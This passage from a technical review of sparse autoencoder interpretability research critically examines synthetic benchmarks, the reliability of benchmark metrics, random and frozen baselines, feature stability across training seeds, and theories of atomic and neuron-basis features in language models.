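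A trained network may also arrange its features better than a random generator does. If two features are often active together, the network makes fewer errors when their directions have little overlap. SynthSAEBench draws its directions without regard to which features are active together.

SynthSAEBench is still the fairer test. Its data satisfy the rule of thumb, supervised probes detect the frequent atoms almost perfectly, and the SAEs train on 200 million points. Failure on it is good evidence that current designs would also fail on a language model with similar features, but nobody knows whether language models have such features.

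Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is in SAE designs and training, not in the hypothesis that features are linear directions. The benchmark supports only the claim about SAE designs and training. Because SAEs can fail even when the linear hypothesis is true, the poor results of SAEs on language models are weak evidence against it, though it could still be false.

### Why success does not carry over

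Success on synthetic data shows that a method works under one set of assumptions. TopK recovered the 3,200 atoms almost perfectly, but not when the same generator used uneven frequencies.

On Gemma-2-2B, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared a trained TopK SAE with versions whose directions or activation patterns were partly or wholly random. The random versions' scores were competitive with the trained SAE's, and the paper suggests that TopK's synthetic success was an artefact of the simple setup. That conclusion is too strong, because if such scores can't show that an SAE has found true features, as the paper mainly argues, then similar scores can't show that TopK missed them either.

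### Language model findings that SynthSAEBench reproduces

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five findings from language models that also appear on their benchmark:

1. Matryoshka SAEs score well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction.
2. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on SAEBench.
3. SAE latents detect concepts less well than supervised probes.
4. Raising L0 increases recall and lowers precision.
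5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

They take this as evidence that results on the benchmark transfer to language models. Some of the matches are weak evidence, because they would appear on almost any data. A detector that fires more often usually gains recall and loses precision, and a probe trained on the true labels should beat a method trained without them. BatchTopK and JumpReLU are also similar by design, since keeping the largest values in a batch amounts to applying a threshold.

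The results for Matryoshka and matching pursuit are more informative, because a less realistic generator might well have ranked those designs differently. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose settings to produce realistic training behaviour, so some agreement is unsurprising. A stronger test would be to use SynthSAEBench to predict a ranking before anyone had measured it on a language model.

### Checking the benchmarks against known atoms

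The first two findings also depend on SAEBench, whose scores may themselves be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tests this by building synthetic versions of three SAEBench measures and comparing them with the true quality of 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. One is sparse probing, and the other two work as follows:

- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the latents linked to one class and checks whether this damages the probe for that class more than the probes for related classes.
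- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a deliberately biased probe and checks whether switching off the latents linked to the bias removes it.

The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the MCC on directions and with F1. A good measure should have a high positive correlation with at least one of them. The probing tasks are combinations of atoms, such as "either of these two atoms is active".

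| Measure | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, but it can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. When the task was to detect a single atom, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 with 16 latents, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

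At its standard setting of 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, with the true atoms and the true codes, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Its correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic model, so a test on only one variant could have made SCR look reliable.

Synthetic data and a real model both provide evidence against TPP and SCR. On Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training when calculated with 500 latents switched off. If the scores tracked SAE quality, this would mean that training makes SAEs worse. The paper recommends dropping both measures.

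Two other SAEBench measures, automated interpretability and causal editing, can't be checked this way because they need real text or a real language model. Both matter for the best-known comparison between trained and random SAEs.

### Frozen directions on real activations

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B alongside three baselines that keep part of the SAE at or near its random starting values:

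- The **frozen decoder** has fixed random columns, and only the encoder learns.
- The **frozen encoder** has fixed random rows, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The **soft-frozen decoder** can learn, but each column must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The baselines score close to trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Interpretability is an automated score for short descriptions of latents. The causal editing test changes latents so that the model gives, for example, a different country for Paris, and checks that its other answers about Paris stay the same.

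No single baseline achieved all three scores. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

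The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. The researchers drew the frozen decoder's columns to match the covariance of the real activations, so the columns aren't fully random.

The frozen decoder's editing score is worse than it looks. The score averages whether an edit changes the intended answer and whether it leaves the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would fail the first, pass the second, and score about 0.5. At layer 19, trained and frozen SAEs all scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so we can learn almost nothing from the test at that layer.

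The soft-frozen decoder has a different weakness as a baseline: it can still learn a great deal. A column can satisfy the constraint and take the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is its random start and u is any direction orthogonal to r. In 2,304 dimensions, a random start is nearly orthogonal to any given feature. The column can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, while the best of 73,728 random columns would typically reach about 0.1. The paper calculates that a column under this constraint has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, which is true, but the column can still contain a large share of it. The encoder has no constraint at all and can learn to detect the feature precisely.

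Tighter constraints make a better test. Requiring a minimum similarity of 0.95 lowers the largest possible share of a feature from 0.6 to about 0.31. Under this constraint, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the one-latent probing score to 0.64, so the baseline remained fairly competitive.

Whether the scores "nearly match" also depends on noise. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, the tests could easily miss small differences. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* estimates that scores from two single runs of the standard one-latent probing test must differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguishable, more than the headline gap of 0.03. A newer version with 113 data sets instead of 5 can resolve differences of 0.004, so the comparison is worth repeating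 with it.

Even the frozen encoder, whose rows are never trained, scored well above the chance level of 0.5 on probing. About 30 per cent of its latents had descriptions that were more than 70 per cent accurate. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by luck. A probing or interpretability score for a new SAE therefore means little until it is compared with the score of a random SAE.

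### Random networks and disagreeing seeds

Another baseline randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the real models.

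The SAEs' high scores may reflect structure in the text that the network never had to learn, rather than artifacts of the SAEs. A network with random weights can still give each word its own direction, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the features are, which should help separate what the network learned from structure already in the text.

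A third check compares training runs that differ only in their random seed, and needs no random baseline. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. Only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity, although TopK had the best recovery in the test with 3,200 atoms.

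Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the model's true features. But the disagreement between runs doesn't prove that most latents are wrong, because if the model has many more features than the SAE has latents, each run could learn a different selection of the rarer ones.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which features fail to reappear across runs. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface forms in the text. The paper also shows, in a synthetic model, that different runs can find the same low-dimensional subspace but divide it into different latents.

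For example, suppose the data are spread evenly around a circle in a plane, and an SAE covers them with three latents 120 degrees apart. Rotating all three by the same angle doesn't change the loss, so their final positions depend on the random seed. The nearest latents of two runs can be up to 60 degrees apart. In about a quarter of pairs of runs, no latent would match one in the other run with a similarity above 0.7, even though both runs had found the plane.

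### Features that are not single directions

In the circle example, the true feature is the whole circle, and none of its directions is special. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that SynthSAEBench has no such features, and they cite Engels and colleagues, who argue that some language model features aren't one-dimensional. Other researchers describe features as manifolds, meaning curves or curved surfaces. Colours and dates are natural candidates because they vary continuously.

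Fel and colleagues base the Minkowski representation hypothesis on the fact that a transformer's attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that sum to one. The output therefore lies inside a polytope, a many-sided solid whose corners are among those vectors. Under this hypothesis, the corners are the meaningful points, and raising one weight always lowers others. In SynthSAEBench, most active coefficients can grow without any other coefficient shrinking. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest adding a softer form of mutual exclusion to imitate the trade-off between weights.

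If these accounts are right, MCC is the wrong measure for some real features, because they have no single atom to match. An SAE might cover a circle usefully with several latents, yet MCC would not count this as recovery. An SAE that perfectly recovers atoms on SynthSAEBench might also break a curved feature into pieces that mean little individually.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reply that manifolds and sparse sums are compatible. If the coefficients of a few atoms rise and fall together in a regular pattern, their sums trace a curve, even when the atoms themselves are orthogonal. They found small sets of SAE features that reproduce the curved arrangements of dates and colours. This shows that a sparse sum can describe such structures, but the model may still compute with the curve as a whole rather than with the individual atoms.

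### Are individual neurons already the features?

Another challenge comes from researchers who think the features have been visible all along. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that superposition is the wrong explanation for neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known examples came from InceptionV1, an early image model with almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools. When the architecture was updated with later improvements, keeping the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis about networks in general.

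Three studies of language models point in the same direction:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in feedforward layers are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of a Qwen model, and its loss rose by just 2.9 per cent.
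- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the model's output, while earlier work had mostly studied what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John".

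Neurons may look less tidy in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Both shares are far above the 8 per cent that Tigges and colleagues reported for their one model. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), notes that nobody can tell whether the methods work on commercial models with unpublished architectures.

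If the neuron results hold up, they would weaken the case for SAEs more than the case for sparse coding. A feedforward layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. This is Az with a dictionary given by the layer's weights. If only a few neurons matter on each token and each has one meaning, the output fits the sparse coding model and nobody needs to learn the atoms. But researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, which adds up the outputs of many layers. Even if every layer met these conditions, the total might not be sparse enough to decode.

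### Probing accuracy on Pythia and Gemma

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether per-sample inference also helps on real activations. They trained classifiers on DL-FISTA codes, SAE codes and raw activations, then compared the classifiers' average accuracy across eight text classification tasks.

| Model | DL-FISTA | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
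| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the raw activations on six. On Pythia, its lead was about as large as the variation between seeds. This ranking agrees with the synthetic experiments with small dictionaries. It is more surprising for Gemma, whose dictionary had 16,384 latents, because DL-FISTA failed in the synthetic experiments with 5,000 or more atoms. A shortage of data may explain that failure.

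Accuracy is only indirect evidence of recovery, because the classifier can combine all the latents and do well even if none of them matches a concept. The tasks also contain familiar combinations of concepts, while per-sample inference had its clearest advantage on unseen ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural text. Such a benchmark would test their synthetic result much more directly.

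### Partial ground truth in real networks

Researchers can sometimes get partial ground truth for a real network. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites two examples. Karvonen and colleagues used models of Othello and chess, where the state of the board provides known features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda built supervised dictionaries for a task in which a language model must identify which of two people a sentence refers to.

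A supervised dictionary gives each labelled property of the input its own direction, such as the name of each person or the order in which the names appear. Researchers can then check how well those directions reconstruct the activations and whether changing them changes the model's answer. If the directions pass both checks, researchers can use them as a standard for an SAE trained on the same activations. If the SAE does much worse, a lack of linear features for the task can't be the reason, because the supervised dictionary contains them.

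Using real activations avoids the main weakness of a synthetic generator, but the researchers must already know which properties matter. An SAE latent that matches none of their labels could be an error or a feature they didn't think of.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues try to connect the sparse coding model to real activations without any labels. They assume that the model's representation of an input is exactly Az, with at most K active atoms out of M and non-negative coefficients. They also assume that no combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling out. From these assumptions they prove what SAEs should find, then check whether real SAEs find it.

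The paper's first theorem extends Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness result, which compared dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. If the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can reproduce the representation exactly with fewer than K active atoms. A dictionary with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K of them on some input. The proof writes each true atom as a combination of atoms from the other dictionary. If that dictionary uses fewer than 2K atoms on every input, each true atom can be paired with a different one of its atoms, so it must have at least M atoms.

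"Varied enough" means that every possible set of K atoms occurs together on some inputs. SynthSAEBench doesn't meet this condition, and real text is unlikely to. The theorem also doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that use K or more atoms at a time.

The second theorem is about SAEs with too few latents. If pᵢ is the probability that atom i is active, and T(m) is the sum of these probabilities over all but the m most frequent atoms, then a nearly optimal dictionary of size m recovers atom i whenever

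pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

for some constant C. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common atoms that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. The theorem assumes that the sparsity is set correctly, that every input has exactly K active atoms and that no atom always appears with another.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. In SynthSAEBench, T(4096) is about 9 and no atom has a probability above 0.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless C is below about 0.05. For a steeper Zipf distribution, with exponent 2, it guarantees recovery of on the order of √m atoms, or about 64 for an SAE with 4,096 latents. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the atoms in simulations.

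A third theorem covers parents and children. It guarantees that a large enough SAE has latents that fire with the parent and with each child, but not that their directions are right. The reason is that

zₚaₚ + z_c a_c = (zₚ + λz_c)aₚ + z_c(a_c − λaₚ)

for any λ, where p is the parent and c the child. With a positive λ, the latents point in different directions but fire on the same inputs as before. Absorption corresponds to λ = −1 when the two coefficients are equal, because the parent's latent then switches off whenever the child is active. Peng and colleagues exclude this by letting the child's coefficient sometimes exceed the parent's, which would make the parent's latent negative. Absorption could still occur in a model where children never fire more strongly than their parents.

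Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on two embedding models, which are networks that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Features in small SAEs persist in larger ones | About 70% of directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match above 0.7 in every larger SAE |
| SAEs trained on different data share features | 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components |
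| Large SAEs recover both parents and children | Average F1 for word prefixes, places and species was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents |

The first result and the 30 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found both fit the theory, though they seem to conflict. Paulo and Belrose compared much larger SAEs, which would contain many more rare features.

The "a" prefix in one of the embedding models is an example of the third prediction. A small SAE had one latent for words starting with "a". Medium-sized SAEs had latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" but no good latent for "a" in general, while the largest SAE had a general "a" latent again. This gap at medium sizes disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest one. The main cause was therefore probably too low an L0, which agrees with the experiments in *Sparse but Wrong*.

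These tests could have contradicted the theory and didn't, but they don't establish that the atoms exist. SAEs trained the same way may make the same mistakes, and a mixture that lowers the loss in one SAE may lower it in another. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, since they must be orthogonal and depend heavily on the data. Recovery of known concepts should improve somewhat with width even for random latents, because a larger SAE offers more candidates. Comparison with frozen SAEs of the same sizes would show how much of the improvement is due to learning.

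Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual streams of language models. Earlier work on Gemma-2-2B found more absorption in wider SAEs, but according to the theory, parent features should eventually return if the SAE is wide enough and has enough active latents. Training still wider SAEs on Gemma, at several values of L0, would test this.
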